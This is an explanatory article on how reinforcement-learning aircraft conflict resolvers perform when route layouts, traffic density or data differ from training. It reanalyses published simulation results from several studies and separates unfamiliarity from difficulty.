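# How learned aircraft conflict resolvers perform outside the conditions they were trained in

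## What a learned conflict resolver is and what it is trained on

A learned conflict resolver is a neural network that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart by instructing them to change speed, heading or altitude. Researchers train these networks in air traffic simulators, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Learned resolvers are appealing partly because a human controller can follow only a limited number of aircraft at once, and delivery drones and air taxis would add many more. The networks often do very well in simulation, but how well they do when the traffic, weather or data differ from their training depends a good deal on what that training contained.

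### How aircraft stay apart today

In most airspace that airliners use, a controller watches one block of sky, called a sector, on a radar display and gives pilots instructions to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (NM; 1 NM is 1.85 km) for most en route traffic, and at 3 NM close to the radar antenna or in specially approved areas, according to its *Section 5. Radar Separation*. Aircraft closer than this horizontally must be at safely different altitudes.

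A *conflict* is a prediction that two aircraft will breach the separation minimum within some look-ahead time, typically a few minutes, if both carry on as they are. A *loss of separation* (LoS) is the breach itself. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) is a far closer approach. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* sets the limit at less than 500 feet, and also counts any case in which a crew reports a collision hazard. According to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022), the technical standard for on-board collision avoidance is stricter about height, counting only approaches within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

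If the controller misses a conflict, automatic ground-based alerts are the next safeguard, and the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) comes into play only if they also fail (FAA, 2022). ACAS, whose best-known version is TCAS, works independently of air traffic control and recommends a climb or descent to the pilots. FAA's *ACAS/TCAS* (2022) calls it a "last resort". According to FAA staff slides, TCAS usually issues an avoidance instruction 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. FAA guidance also warns that ACAS alone does not ensure safe separation in every case, and some aircraft do not have it. The European Union (2025) requires it on turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats, and exempts unmanned aircraft.

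A learned resolver takes over the controller's layer. Its job is to remove conflicts minutes ahead, so that nothing behind it has to act.

### One resolver, step by step

Brittain and Wei (2019) describe a simple resolver in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*. Their simulated sector holds 30 Boeing 747-400s on fixed routes. In one layout, three routes cross at two intersections; in the other, two routes merge into one. Aircraft enter at random intervals of 4, 5 or 6 minutes and cannot leave their routes, so the network can change only their speed. Each aircraft runs the same control loop every 12 seconds of simulated time.

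The network's input, called the observation, is a list of numbers. For the ownship (the aircraft under control), these are the distance left to fly, the speed, the acceleration, the distance to the intersection, a route number and the required separation. The network gets the same items for the three closest relevant intruders, plus the distance to each. An intruder is relevant if it is on the same route or a conflicting one and has not yet passed the intersection. Brittain and Wei found this filter critical because training struggled to converge without it. The observation contains no map and gives each aircraft's position only as a route number and a distance left to fly.

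The policy, the trained rule that maps observations to actions, uses these numbers to pick one of three speeds: the slowest cruise speed the aircraft type allows, the current speed, or the fastest cruise speed it allows.

Then comes the reward, which depends only on the distance d, in nautical miles, to the nearest other aircraft:

- −1 if d is below 3
- −0.1 + 0.005·d if d is between 3 and 10
- 0 otherwise

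An aircraft just outside 3 NM therefore loses 0.085 points per step and one just inside 10 NM loses 0.05, while a breach costs a full point, roughly twelve times the price of a near miss. Both aircraft in a breach pay and the others do not. Delay, fuel and the number of speed changes cost nothing. (In a 2020 successor, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, added a charge of 0.001 per speed change, because controllers do not issue instructions without need.)

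Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses these scores to train a policy. The network outputs a probability for each of the three speeds and an estimate V of the total reward still to come. After an action, the algorithm computes R, the sum of the rewards that followed, with each reward multiplied by 0.99 for every step of delay. It then computes the advantage A = R − V, which is positive when the reward was higher than the network estimated. A breach five minutes ahead is 25 steps away and still counts at about 78% of its full weight, so the network can learn to slow an aircraft long before it reaches the crossing.

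The update then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The "proximal" part limits how far one update can go. If r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A , clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well. Raising it to 0.36 improves the objective; raising it further gains nothing, so a single lucky episode cannot overturn the policy.

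All the aircraft run copies of one network, and their pooled experience updates one set of weights. Brittain and Wei chose this design to encourage cooperation, and it also lets the same network serve any number of aircraft. But it means that every other aircraft the network met in training was running the same policy, which matters a great deal when the network is used outside training.

### What the 99.97% measures

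Brittain and Wei trained for 20,000 episodes on the crossing layout, which took less than four days, and for 5,000 on the merging layout. They then ran the trained policy for 200 more episodes on each layout and reported that it resolved 99.97% of conflicts at the intersections and 100% at the merge.

Brittain and Wei define a conflict as a distance below 3 NM, so in the usual terms they counted losses of separation, not predictions of them. Their percentage is the average share of aircraft that left the sector without losing separation, 29.99 out of 30, and the denominator includes aircraft that were never in danger. The standard deviation they give, 0.141, is what would result if a single pair lost separation in one episode and the other 199 episodes were clean, so the whole difference between the two layouts is probably one event. Two hundred clean episodes are also not much of a guarantee,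 because a policy that failed in one episode out of a hundred would still get through 200 without a failure about 13% of the time.

The test episodes came from the same generator as the training episodes, with identical routes, aircraft type, entry points and available speeds. Only the random entry times differed. The results are good evidence that the network had not simply memorised a sequence of moves, but they don't show how it would perform in any other sector. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) cites recent studies in which networks match or beat traditional rules in complex encounters between many aircraft, so the 2019 figures are best treated as historical results.

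They also show why the distance behind a percentage has to travel with it. Studies of learned resolvers use at least four:

| Distance | In metres | What closer means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 NM | 9,260 | Loss of separation | FAA en route minimum, and studies that adopt it |
| 3 NM | 5,556 | Loss of separation | FAA minimum near the antenna; Brittain and Wei; Brittain and colleagues |
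| 500 feet | 152 | Near mid-air collision | FAA incident reports, and some simulation studies |
| 100 metres | 100 | Near mid-air collision | Other simulation studies |

When aircraft cross at random and take no avoiding action, the number of times they pass within a given distance of each other is proportional to that distance. The same traffic without a resolver would therefore produce two thirds more losses of separation with a 5 NM threshold than with a 3 NM one, and about 50% more near mid-air collisions with a 500-foot threshold than with a 100-metre one.

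### BlueSky

Brittain and Wei's sector ran in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator used in many studies of learned resolvers. Jacco Hoekstra and Joost Ellerbroek started it at Delft University of Technology out of frustration with how their field tested new concepts. In *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project* (2016), they complained that researchers devised their own metrics and almost always got positive results, so nobody could tell which of several incompatible proposals was best. They argued that comparing proposals requires common scenarios, metrics and tools. BlueSky provides a free common tool in which users can write traffic scenarios in plain text files and plug in their own methods of resolving conflicts. Hoekstra (2025) counted more than 100 citations of the 2016 paper and 236 copies of the code that other developers had made to work on.

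Studies that use the same simulator, BlueSky, do not always use the same scenarios. Brittain and Wei designed their own two sectors in 2019, and the 2020 team designed three new ones. The studies do share the simulator's simplifications. Manufacturers treat aircraft performance data as commercially sensitive, so Hoekstra and Ellerbroek set out to build performance models from public specifications and recorded flights. They expected this to produce realistic trajectories but thought fuel consumption would be much harder to model. When researchers both train and test in BlueSky, any error in how it simulates real flight is present in both stages and cannot show up in the test score.

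### Distribution shift

PPO finds a policy with a high average reward over the situations the simulator generated. Those situations, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. A situation that never occurred adds nothing to the average, so training does not directly shape what the policy does there. The network still outputs three probabilities for any input, and it has no fourth output for handing the decision to a human. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a policy encounters in use and those it was trained on.

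Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, reviewed the PPO networks for aircraft separation, including Brittain and Wei's line of work, and concluded that a slight change in the test environment can lower their performance. Guo and colleagues later tried to fix this weakness by adding a safety module. The survey also treats the move from any simulator to reality as a distribution shift in itself.

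Use can depart from training in six main ways. Brittain and Wei's set-up illustrates most of them:

1. Route layout. The sector has crossing angles, spacings or merges that training lacked. Where the observation gives position as a route number and a distance, the same numbers describe a different geometry on a different map.
2. Traffic density. Aircraft arrive closer together, or more of them matter at once than the three neighbours in the observation.
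3. Wind and intent. Wind changes speed over the ground, and aircraft turn or climb because their flight plans require it, so their present motion stops being a good guide to where they will be. In the 2019 sector every aircraft stayed on its route.
4. Surveillance quality. Positions arrive late, contain errors or go missing. Brittain and colleagues assumed in 2020 that each aircraft has the position and motion of every intruder, for instance through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, usually from satellite navigation.
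5. Behaviour of other aircraft. A pilot ignores an instruction, or another operator's drone runs different software. Brittain and Wei objected to NASA's arrival-scheduling tools because one uncooperative aircraft could upset the schedule, yet their own training traffic contained no uncooperative aircraft.
6. Deliberate attack. Someone falsifies the data and picks the error that does most harm. Wind and radar noise hit a policy's weak points only by chance, whereas an attacker can go looking for them.

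In practice these overlap. A new route layout usually changes the density at the crossings, and strong wind causes errors in predicted positions, much as a bad position report does.

### Unfamiliar or just harder

A network's score may fall in a new setting because the network failed to generalise, or because the setting is harder. In a harder setting, any method would score worse, including one trained there. Brittain and Wei suspected that some arrangements of traffic make it impossible to keep aircraft 3 NM apart by changing their speeds, and said they would hand those cases to a human controller. A setting can also be unfamiliar without being harder, such as light traffic on a mirror-image map.

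The two effects can be separated by training a second network in the new setting. Write S(X→Y) for the score of a network trained in setting X and run in setting Y. Then the drop from setting A to setting B splits in two:

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

The first bracket measures difficulty and the second measures unfamiliarity. In an invented example, a network scores 99 in the setting it was trained in and 75 in a new one, while a network trained in the new setting scores 90 there. Of the 24-point drop, 9 points come from difficulty and 15 from unfamiliarity. The split depends on how well the second network was trained. If its training stopped too early, S(B→B) is too low and the transferred network looks better than it is.

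An easier check is to run a policy with no skill. Brittain and colleagues did this in 2020 by choosing speeds at random, and 17.77, 10.36 and 17.45 of 30 aircraft still got through their three layouts without a loss of separation. A transferred network's score should therefore be compared with these figures, not with zero. A network that scored 18 in the first layout would have kept essentially nothing of what it had learned. In the same study, the trained network kept its score as the number of aircraft rose from 10 to 100, but this mostly didn't test a shift from the training conditions, because the gaps between arrivals stayed the same and the stream of traffic became longer but no denser.

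The other standard control is a geometric method, which computes a manoeuvre from positions and velocities without learning. A common choice is the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), which treats aircraft like electric charges that repel each other. It assumes both aircraft keep their current velocities. If x is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and v its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(x·v)/|v|², at a distance d = |x + v·t|. There is a conflict if d is smaller than the required separation R and the breach would begin within the look-ahead time. MVP then changes the ownship's velocity by about (R − d)/t, directed away from where the intruder will be at closest approach. With a 5 NM minimum and a predicted miss distance of 2 NM in five minutes, the change is 3 NM in five minutes, or 36 knots sideways. The intruder's own calculation moves it the opposite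 way, so the two aircraft coordinate without exchanging messages. When there are several intruders, MVP adds the velocity changes together.

MVP is not trained, so a new map cannot be unfamiliar to it in the way it can be to a network. If both perform worse on the new map, that suggests the map is harder, while a drop in the network's performance alone points to its training. This inference is weaker when the new setting breaks MVP's own assumptions of straight flight and accurate positions. *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, 2024) tests MVP and related geometric rules under position uncertainty because bad data can degrade untrained methods too.

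### What each kind of evidence can establish

A transfer test measures how a policy trained in one setting performs when run unchanged in another. A poor result can prove that the policy does not generalise, but a good result in a second sector is weak evidence about a third unless researchers know what the sectors have in common. Disturbance experiments add increasing amounts of wind, noise or delay and record the level at which performance starts to degrade. They are informative to the extent that the simulated errors resemble real ones. A common shortcut is to add independent random noise to every reading, which is easier for a policy to handle than a receiver error that stays in the same direction for minutes.

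A successful attack experiment proves that a harmful input exists, so the worst case is at least that bad, though the input may need access no real attacker would have. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not look hard enough. Mathematical proofs cover every input in a stated region, including those nobody thought to test, but their scope is limited. Razzaghi and colleagues judged that formal methods could so far validate only very simple properties of shallow networks, and a proof about a network does not show that its radar data was correct. Systematic searches fall between attacks and proofs. They find failures that random testing would miss, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

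Only operational records and trials with controllers contain real weather, real pilots and real surveillance faults. But serious events are rare, and showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in N flights takes roughly 3N flights without a failure. In a trial where a controller can overrule the resolver, the results also depend on the controller, who may have corrected the errors that the trial was meant to reveal.

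## Experiments in route layouts the network has not seen

No two sectors have the same routes, so a resolver that works only on the routes it trained on would need retraining and new safety evidence for every sector. A transfer test directly checks whether a resolver works on routes it has not seen. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, trained a policy in the simplest of four simulated sectors and ran it unchanged in the other three.

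### One sector learned, three new ones

Sectors A to D were simulated in BlueSky. Sectors A and B have the same layouts as sectors A and B in the 2020 study by Brittain and colleagues. The resolver is also close to theirs, with one shared network, a speed instruction every 12 seconds and a separation minimum of 3 NM. The inputs differ in that the 2020 network received each aircraft's route number, while the 2021 network received its location and heading.

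Aircraft entered each route 3 to 6 minutes apart. An aircraft that lost separation was removed from the simulation, so it could not cause a second breach. The score is the number of aircraft that left the sector without losing separation, averaged over 50 simulations.

The maximum score is almost certainly 30, although Guo and colleagues do not state how many aircraft each simulation contained. The 2020 study used 30 aircraft, and one variant of the 2021 policy averaged exactly 30.00 in sector C, as it would if all 30 aircraft got through in every run.

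| Sector | Traffic | Policy alone | With input jitter | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Normal | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | Normal | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | Normal | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |
| B | Dense | 22.60 | – | – | 26.40 |
| C | Dense | 18.80 | – | – | 29.20 |
| D | Dense | 20.87 | – | – | 24.40 |
| B | Light | 27.40 | – | – | 27.83 |
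| C | Light | 28.00 | – | – | 30.00 |
| D | Light | 26.17 | – | – | 26.80 |

In normal traffic, 14% to 22% of aircraft lost separation under the policy alone, depending on the sector. For comparison, the 2020 network scored 29.99 when Brittain and colleagues tested it in sector A, where it had trained. The design is several years old and the figures are weak evidence about current networks, but few studies have measured the effect as clearly.

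### How much of the drop is unfamiliarity

Guo and colleagues did not train a policy on layouts B, C or D, so their paper has no reference score to separate the effect of an unfamiliar layout from the effect of a difficult one.

For sector B the 2020 study fills the gap. Brittain and colleagues trained a network of nearly the same design on B itself, and it scored 30 out of 30 in all 200 test episodes. Using the split from the previous section, with 29.99 for A→A, 30.00 for B→B and 24.60 for A→B:

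29.99 − 24.60 = (29.99 − 30.00) + (30.00 − 24.60)

Unfamiliarity accounts for all of the drop, at 5.40 points, and difficulty for −0.01. Sector B is harder to learn, since the 2020 network needed 17,390 episodes to reach a perfect average there and only 3,994 in A, but a trained network can handle B without error. The calculation uses scores from a network with slightly different inputs. Even if the 2021 design could score only 28 when trained on B, unfamiliarity would account for 3.4 points of the drop and difficulty for 2.

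In sector B, the transferred policy scored about 73% of the way from random speed choices (10.36) to a perfect score, so some of what it learned in sector A also applied there.

Sector C has no trained reference either (it is not the sector that Brittain and colleagues call C). But the table shows that the same network with dropout scored 30.00 there, so some way of choosing speeds gets every aircraft through, and the 4.31 aircraft the policy lost without dropout were avoidable losses. The same argument doesn't work for D, where the best score recorded in normal traffic is 26.20. Perhaps no policy limited to speed changes could do much better there.

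The density results support the same conclusion. In the dense runs, aircraft entered every 2.6 to 3 minutes, just below the shortest gaps in training, so each route carried about 60% more traffic than the training average. In sector C the policy's score fell from 25.69 to 18.80, which means 37% of aircraft lost separation. With both safety methods switched on, the same network scored 29.20 in the same traffic, so dense traffic in C was also manageable. In light traffic, with gaps of 6 to 10 minutes, between 2.00 and 3.83 aircraft per simulation still lost separation under the policy alone. Lighter traffic therefore reduced the losses caused by the new layouts but did not eliminate them.

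### What jitter and dropout recovered

Both safety methods leave the trained network as it is and query it several times for each decision.

- Input jitter works on the observation. Guo and colleagues rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1, made five copies, and added a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each input in each copy. The five copies then voted on the speed.
- Dropout works on the network. It switches off a random fifth of the units in two of the network's layers. Five passes with different units switched off give five answers, and the final speed is drawn at random in proportion to how often each came up.

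The combined version makes five jittered copies and runs five dropout passes on each, for 25 passes per decision. It then draws one speed per copy and takes a vote among the five speeds.

Adding errors to accurate data probably helps because training places the boundaries between "slow down" and "hold speed" sensibly only for situations that occurred in training. Elsewhere the boundaries fall partly by accident, so a small patch of inputs can produce a bad answer while the inputs around it produce a good one. Voting over the surrounding inputs removes such patches. The jitter is large: if the location input spans a sector 100 NM wide, ±0.1 moves an aircraft by up to 10 NM, more than three times the separation minimum. The policy improves under errors of this size, which suggests that many of its unaided decisions in the new sectors depended on details of position that were irrelevant to the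 conflict.

Voting can only choose among the answers the network gives to similar inputs. In sector C, this was enough to recover nearly all the lost aircraft. In sector B, jitter recovered 4.00 of the 5.40 lost aircraft, and in sector D the best method recovered 2.72 of 6.52. Combining the two methods never beat the better one alone, and in C and D it did worse than either. This is some evidence against the idea that each method corrects for a separate kind of uncertainty.

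The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Guo and colleagues report averages without standard deviations, and they tested one trained policy. If the standard deviation between simulations is about 3 aircraft, as it was for the random policy in 2020, a difference of less than about 1.2 between two averages over 50 runs could easily be chance. The drops in the new sectors are well above that threshold, but the gains in light traffic in B and D (0.43 and 0.63) are below it.

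### How the inputs tie a network to one map

A network that trains on a single layout can do well by learning responses that work only in that layout. Suppose two routes always cross 50 NM east and 50 NM north of the sector's corner, and the observation gives absolute positions. The network can learn to slow an aircraft that is 20 NM short of that point whenever another aircraft is equally close on the other route. This earns as much reward as a general rule about converging aircraft, so training does not favour the general rule. If the crossing moves 20 NM east, the network still slows aircraft approaching the old crossing point and fails to slow those approaching the new one.

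Relative inputs remove this possibility. If the ownship is at p and the intruder at q, rotating the whole map by R and shifting it by c moves them to Rp + c and Rq + c. The difference between their positions becomes R(q − p), which has the same length as q − p, so the distance between the aircraft is unchanged. The direction to the intruder and the ownship's heading turn by the same angle, so the intruder's bearing from the ownship's nose is also unchanged. A network that receives only such quantities gives the same answer wherever an encounter takes place and however it is oriented. A network given absolute positions would have to learn this from examples at many places and angles, and one sector with a few fixed routes supplies hardly any.

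Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, built their observation this way. For each intruder the network receives the distance to the separation boundary (5 NM) and to the NMAC boundary (500 feet), the relative bearing, and the relative velocity in two parts: a radial part along the line joining the aircraft, and a tangential part at right angles to it. These numbers are enough to work out the closest approach as MVP does. With distance d, radial speed u and tangential speed w, it is

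d · |w| / √(u² + w²)

If an intruder is 10 NM away, closing at 120 knots with a tangential speed of 50 knots, its relative speed is 130 knots. The two aircraft will pass 3.8 NM apart in a little over four minutes, inside the 5 NM minimum, and this calculation is the same over any city.

However, relative inputs can leave out useful information from the map. Aziz and Wei's observation omits the route ahead, so the network has no advance information that an intruder is about to turn. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) keeps more of the map by adding waypoint positions, relative to the ownship, to the usual relative heading, altitude, bearing and distance.

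A fixed number of input slots also ties a network to one layout. An ordinary network takes a list of fixed length, so the designer has to decide how many intruders to include, and which. Three were enough for the two simple sectors of 2019. On a map with more crossings, the fourth or fifth aircraft may be the dangerous one, and the network never receives it. Distance is a poor way to choose which intruders to include, because a close one may clear the crossing well before the ownship arrives, while one further off arrives at the same moment. Brittain and colleagues called the tuned number of slots a limit on moving a network to new environments. In the hardest of their layouts, a network with five slots scored 28.76 or 28.52 out of 30, depending on how they chose the five, and a network without slots scored 30.00, although both had trained on that layout.

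Brittain and colleagues replaced the slots with an attention network. It turns the ownship's data into a vector s and each intruder's data into a vector h, and calculates a weight for every intruder:

weight of intruder i = exp(s·W·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·W·hⱼ)

W is a table of learned numbers, the same for every intruder. The network then averages the intruder vectors using weights that depend on their scores and add up to one. The result has the same length for two intruders or forty, and their order makes no difference. The network can therefore accept any number of aircraft, but it may not handle every number well. If one dangerous intruder scores 2 points above the rest, it gets 71% of the weight when there are three others, but only 27% when there are twenty. The network could learn to give dangerous intruders much higher scores, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

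Researchers disagree about whether choosing intruders by hand is a fault. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2023), in *Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that it builds human bias into the system. *General real-time three-dimensional multi-aircraft conflict resolution method using multi-agent reinforcement learning* deliberately filters intruders, showing each aircraft only its imminent threats so that the policy will generalise. The argument for filtering is that an encounter with two imminent threats looks much the same in any sector, however many harmless aircraft surround it. But the filter has to identify the threats correctly.

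Removing the slots was evidently not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues' network used attention and could accept any number of intruders, yet it lost separation for about one aircraft in six across the three new sectors. Its inputs included absolute locations and headings, and it was trained on one map.

### Training on many layouts

Training on more route layouts is an alternative to changing the network's inputs. Brittain and colleagues trained a single network from random weights on their three layouts, picking one at random for each episode. It learned to get all 30 aircraft through in 37,172 episodes, compared with 68,912 for training on the hardest layout alone. Brittain and colleagues suggest that the easier layouts taught simple skills first and that the variety discouraged over-fitting. A network that takes route numbers as inputs can therefore still handle several layouts, provided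 it has trained on all of them.

They then repeated the exercise with a network that had already mastered the hardest layout. It needed only 908 further episodes, or 15 to 20 minutes of computing. Quick retraining like this is a realistic way to adapt to a new sector, if someone can simulate the sector accurately. But it changes the network's weights, so tests of the old network no longer cover the system in use.

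Unlike the experiments above, those by Aziz and Wei tested the network on a map that was not used in training. In their training setting, two straight routes cross a circular sector with a radius of 30 NM. New endpoints are drawn for every episode, so the crossing angle can be anything from 0° to 180°. Between 1 and 20 aircraft enter, with preferred speeds of 60 to 120 knots. The aircraft are air taxis that can hover, and each second the network makes each one speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or hold its speed. The reward is higher for flying near the preferred speed when there is no conflict, and an NMAC reduces it by 100 points. Training covered about 75 days of simulated traffic.

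The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, and it compares every aircraft with every other. Aziz and Wei trained versions with one, two and three layers, three times each from different random starts, and ran them for 1,000 episodes in each of three new layouts: (a) three routes that merge, (b) the same kind of merge followed by a four-way crossing, and (c) randomly generated routes, each with a bend. They also rotated (a) and (b) by a random angle each time, which should not affect performance because the network's inputs are relative. The baseline was an older network built from attention alone.

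The table compares the one-layer transformer, which Aziz and Wei judged the best, with the baseline. Time in LoS is the total for all pairs of aircraft in an episode, in seconds.

| Layout | Aircraft per episode | NMACs, transformer | NMACs, baseline | Time in LoS, transformer | Time in LoS, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 1–20 | 0.005 | 0.081 | 1,016 | 2,191 |
| (a) Merge | 1–20 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 30 | 225 |
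| (b) Merge and crossing | 1–20 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 97 | 556 |
| (c) Random bent routes | 1–10 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 1,569 | 1,486 |

The NMAC figures are small enough that the number of events can be inferred from the published averages and standard deviations, which fit a count of two aircraft per event over 3,000 episodes (1,000 for each of the three training runs). On that reading, the transformer had one event in layout (a), none in (b) and five in (c), while the baseline had 7, 15 and 18. Six events against 40 is a real difference. Given the average number of aircraft in each layout, the transformer's six events come to roughly one NMAC per 13,000 flights, before allowing for any that on-board collision avoidance would prevent.

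Aziz and Wei's overall averages, 678 seconds in LoS for the transformer and 1,115 for the model it was compared with, include the training setting. Over the three new layouts alone, the averages are about 565 and 756, so the transformer's advantage shrinks from 39% to 25%.

### How new the new layouts were

Two of the three new layouts were much easier than the one used for training, so the results support a narrower claim than Aziz and Wei's conclusion that their approach is adaptable across structured and unstructured airspace. The one-layer transformer spent 1,016 seconds per episode in loss of separation in the training setting and 30 in layout (a). Heavier traffic in training does not explain the difference, because with eleven or more aircraft in the sector at once, the figures were 4,060 seconds and 79.

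Two features of the set-up probably make (a) and (b) easier than the training layouts. In training, an aircraft that prefers 120 knots can come up behind one that prefers 60, and neither is allowed to leave the route. In (a) and (b) every aircraft prefers 110 knots, so none needs to overtake another. Training also includes routes that meet almost head-on, where changing speed can delay the encounter but can't produce a safe passing distance, whereas merging routes lead all aircraft out in the same direction.

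The number of aircraft also never exceeded the training range, and in (c) the maximum was half as high. These experiments test new route layouts with familiar or lighter traffic. Separate experiments test how networks perform with more aircraft than they trained on.

Layout (c), the hard one, produced 1,480 seconds in LoS with four to six aircraft present at once, more than the training setting produced with six to ten (1,120). The transformer also lost its lead in time in LoS, averaging 83 seconds worse than the baseline, though episodes varied so widely that the gap could be chance. Over a whole episode, pairs of aircraft spent a combined 26 minutes (1,569 seconds) closer than 5 NM. Aziz and Wei note that some of these random layouts may have no solution unless every aircraft hovers, so they allowed an aircraft in LoS to leave the simulation early if it could slow to a stop. This rule shortens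 the time in LoS and removes aircraft before they can come closer, which makes both safety figures look better. Nobody trained a network on (c), so it is unknown how much of the 1,569 seconds a better-prepared one would have avoided.

Hovering matters beyond this rule, because a vehicle that can stop in the air can avoid near mid-air collisions (NMACs) much more easily with speed changes alone. Guo and colleagues' jets had to keep moving. The two studies also differ in separation minimum, scoring, inputs and variety of training, so the better result of 2026 cannot be attributed specifically to relative inputs. Showing that would require training two networks on the same random crossings, one with absolute positions and one with relative ones, which neither team did. The baseline's results are suggestive, though. It too had fewer NMACs in every new layout than in the training setting, and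 Aziz and Wei attribute the transformer's lead to its architecture alone, which implies that the baseline had the same inputs and training.

The three-layer transformer had the lowest time in LoS of the four networks in the training setting, 899 seconds, but the highest in (a) and (b), 713 and 599 seconds. Its NMACs in (b) were nearly double its training figure. Anyone who chose a network by time in LoS on the training map would have picked the one that transferred worst to the merging layouts. Aziz and Wei suspect that the deeper network either needed longer training or learned to prioritize the reward for keeping to its preferred speed.

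### Eight urban configurations

Fremond, Xu and Inalhan (2025), in *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, addressed the missing reference scores more directly. Their resolver, developed at Cranfield University, runs on the ground and gives drones and air taxis both speed and flight-level instructions, which gives it another option when speed changes alone can't resolve a conflict. It processes intruders one at a time with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence and so can handle any number of them. They set up eight configurations of cruising traffic, ranging from one intersection to several, in which aircraft either shared routes or had their own volumes of airspace. They tested models trained in one configuration on others and judged safety by standards from airborne collision avoidance.

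If each configuration has its own trained model, the score of a model transferred from another configuration can be compared with the score of the model trained there. Unlike the other two designs, this one therefore makes it possible to calculate, for any pair of configurations, how much of a drop in performance comes from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity. It also allows transfer to be tested in both directions. Guo and colleagues only tested transfer from a simple sector to more complex ones, and a network trained on several crossings may well cope better with one crossing than a network trained on one crossing copes with several.

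Fremond and colleagues conclude that their solver adapts to the range of urban configurations, but the strength of the evidence depends on which model produced the results. The last of their nine cases covers all possible configurations in cruise. If a model was trained on that case, its training already included the other eight, so its scores on them reflect the breadth of its training. Only models trained on one configuration and tested on another can provide evidence of transfer. None of the nine cases includes climbs and descents around landing sites.

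## Experiments at traffic densities the network has not seen

Traffic in a sector can double between a quiet hour and a busy one, so a resolver will meet unfamiliar densities even on the routes it trained on. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped in dense traffic, but the layout was also unfamiliar. Two studies from Delft University of Technology changed density alone. Both suggest that a network trained in dense traffic usually performs well in sparser traffic, while one trained in sparse traffic performs badly in denser traffic.

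### What changes when the sky fills up

Suppose that no aircraft manoeuvres. An aircraft moving at average speed v relative to the others sweeps, over a time t, a strip of length v·t and width 2R, where R is the separation minimum. Any aircraft inside the strip comes too close. With ρ aircraft per unit of area, each aircraft has on average

2·R·v·ρ·t

losses of separation. An area A holds ρ·A aircraft, and each loss involves two of them, so the total is

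R·v·ρ²·A·t

Doubling the density doubles the losses per aircraft and quadruples the total. Drones that fly at 10 m/s in random directions at one altitude have an average relative speed of 12.7 m/s, which is 4/π times their own speed. With a 50-metre minimum, a common choice in drone research, the formula gives these figures for an area of 144 square NM:

| Drones per square NM | Losses per drone per hour | Total losses per hour | Chance that another begins within two minutes |
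|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 385 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 5.3 | 1,540 | 16% |
| 6 | 8.0 | 3,460 | 23% |

The last column is the chance that a drone enters a second encounter before the first is over. Overlapping encounters are harder, because a turn that resolves one may cause the other. When the density triples, the number of overlaps rises about 25-fold.

Avoidance then adds conflicts of its own. A drone that turns away from one neighbour enters airspace it would not otherwise have crossed, and may meet someone else there. As a rough model, suppose each manoeuvre creates k new conflicts on average. Then n original conflicts grow to

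n·(1 + k + k² + …) = n / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. A detour meets more aircraft in fuller airspace, so k rises with density. If k is 0.4, avoidance multiplies the number of conflicts by 1.7. If twice the traffic pushes k to 0.8, it multiplies them by 5, and at k = 1 the chain never dies out. A method can therefore work well up to some density and collapse soon after it.

Detours also keep aircraft in the air longer. The number of aircraft airborne equals the take-off rate times the average flight time, so a policy that makes flights 50% longer puts 50% more aircraft in the air at the same take-off rate. When every aircraft runs the same policy, that policy partly determines how much traffic it has to handle.

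### Learned corrections to an older system

Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this feedback early on. They began with an existing type of collision avoidance: a table that scores each possible turn in an encounter with one intruder, computed much as for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. With several intruders, the system gives each turn its worst score across all of them and picks the turn whose worst score is highest. A neural network then learned a correction to the scores:

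final score = (1 − w) · table score + w · correction

where w sets how much the correction counts. The network's inputs covered the four closest intruders together, along with the aircraft's destination, while the table handles one intruder at a time.

Li and colleagues simulated aircraft flying between random points in a 10 km by 10 km area, at five take-off rates. They counted an approach within 150 metres as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The table gives route length relative to a straight line.

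| Take-offs per km² per hour | NMAC rate, no avoidance | NMAC rate, table | NMAC rate, corrected | Route length, table | Route length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
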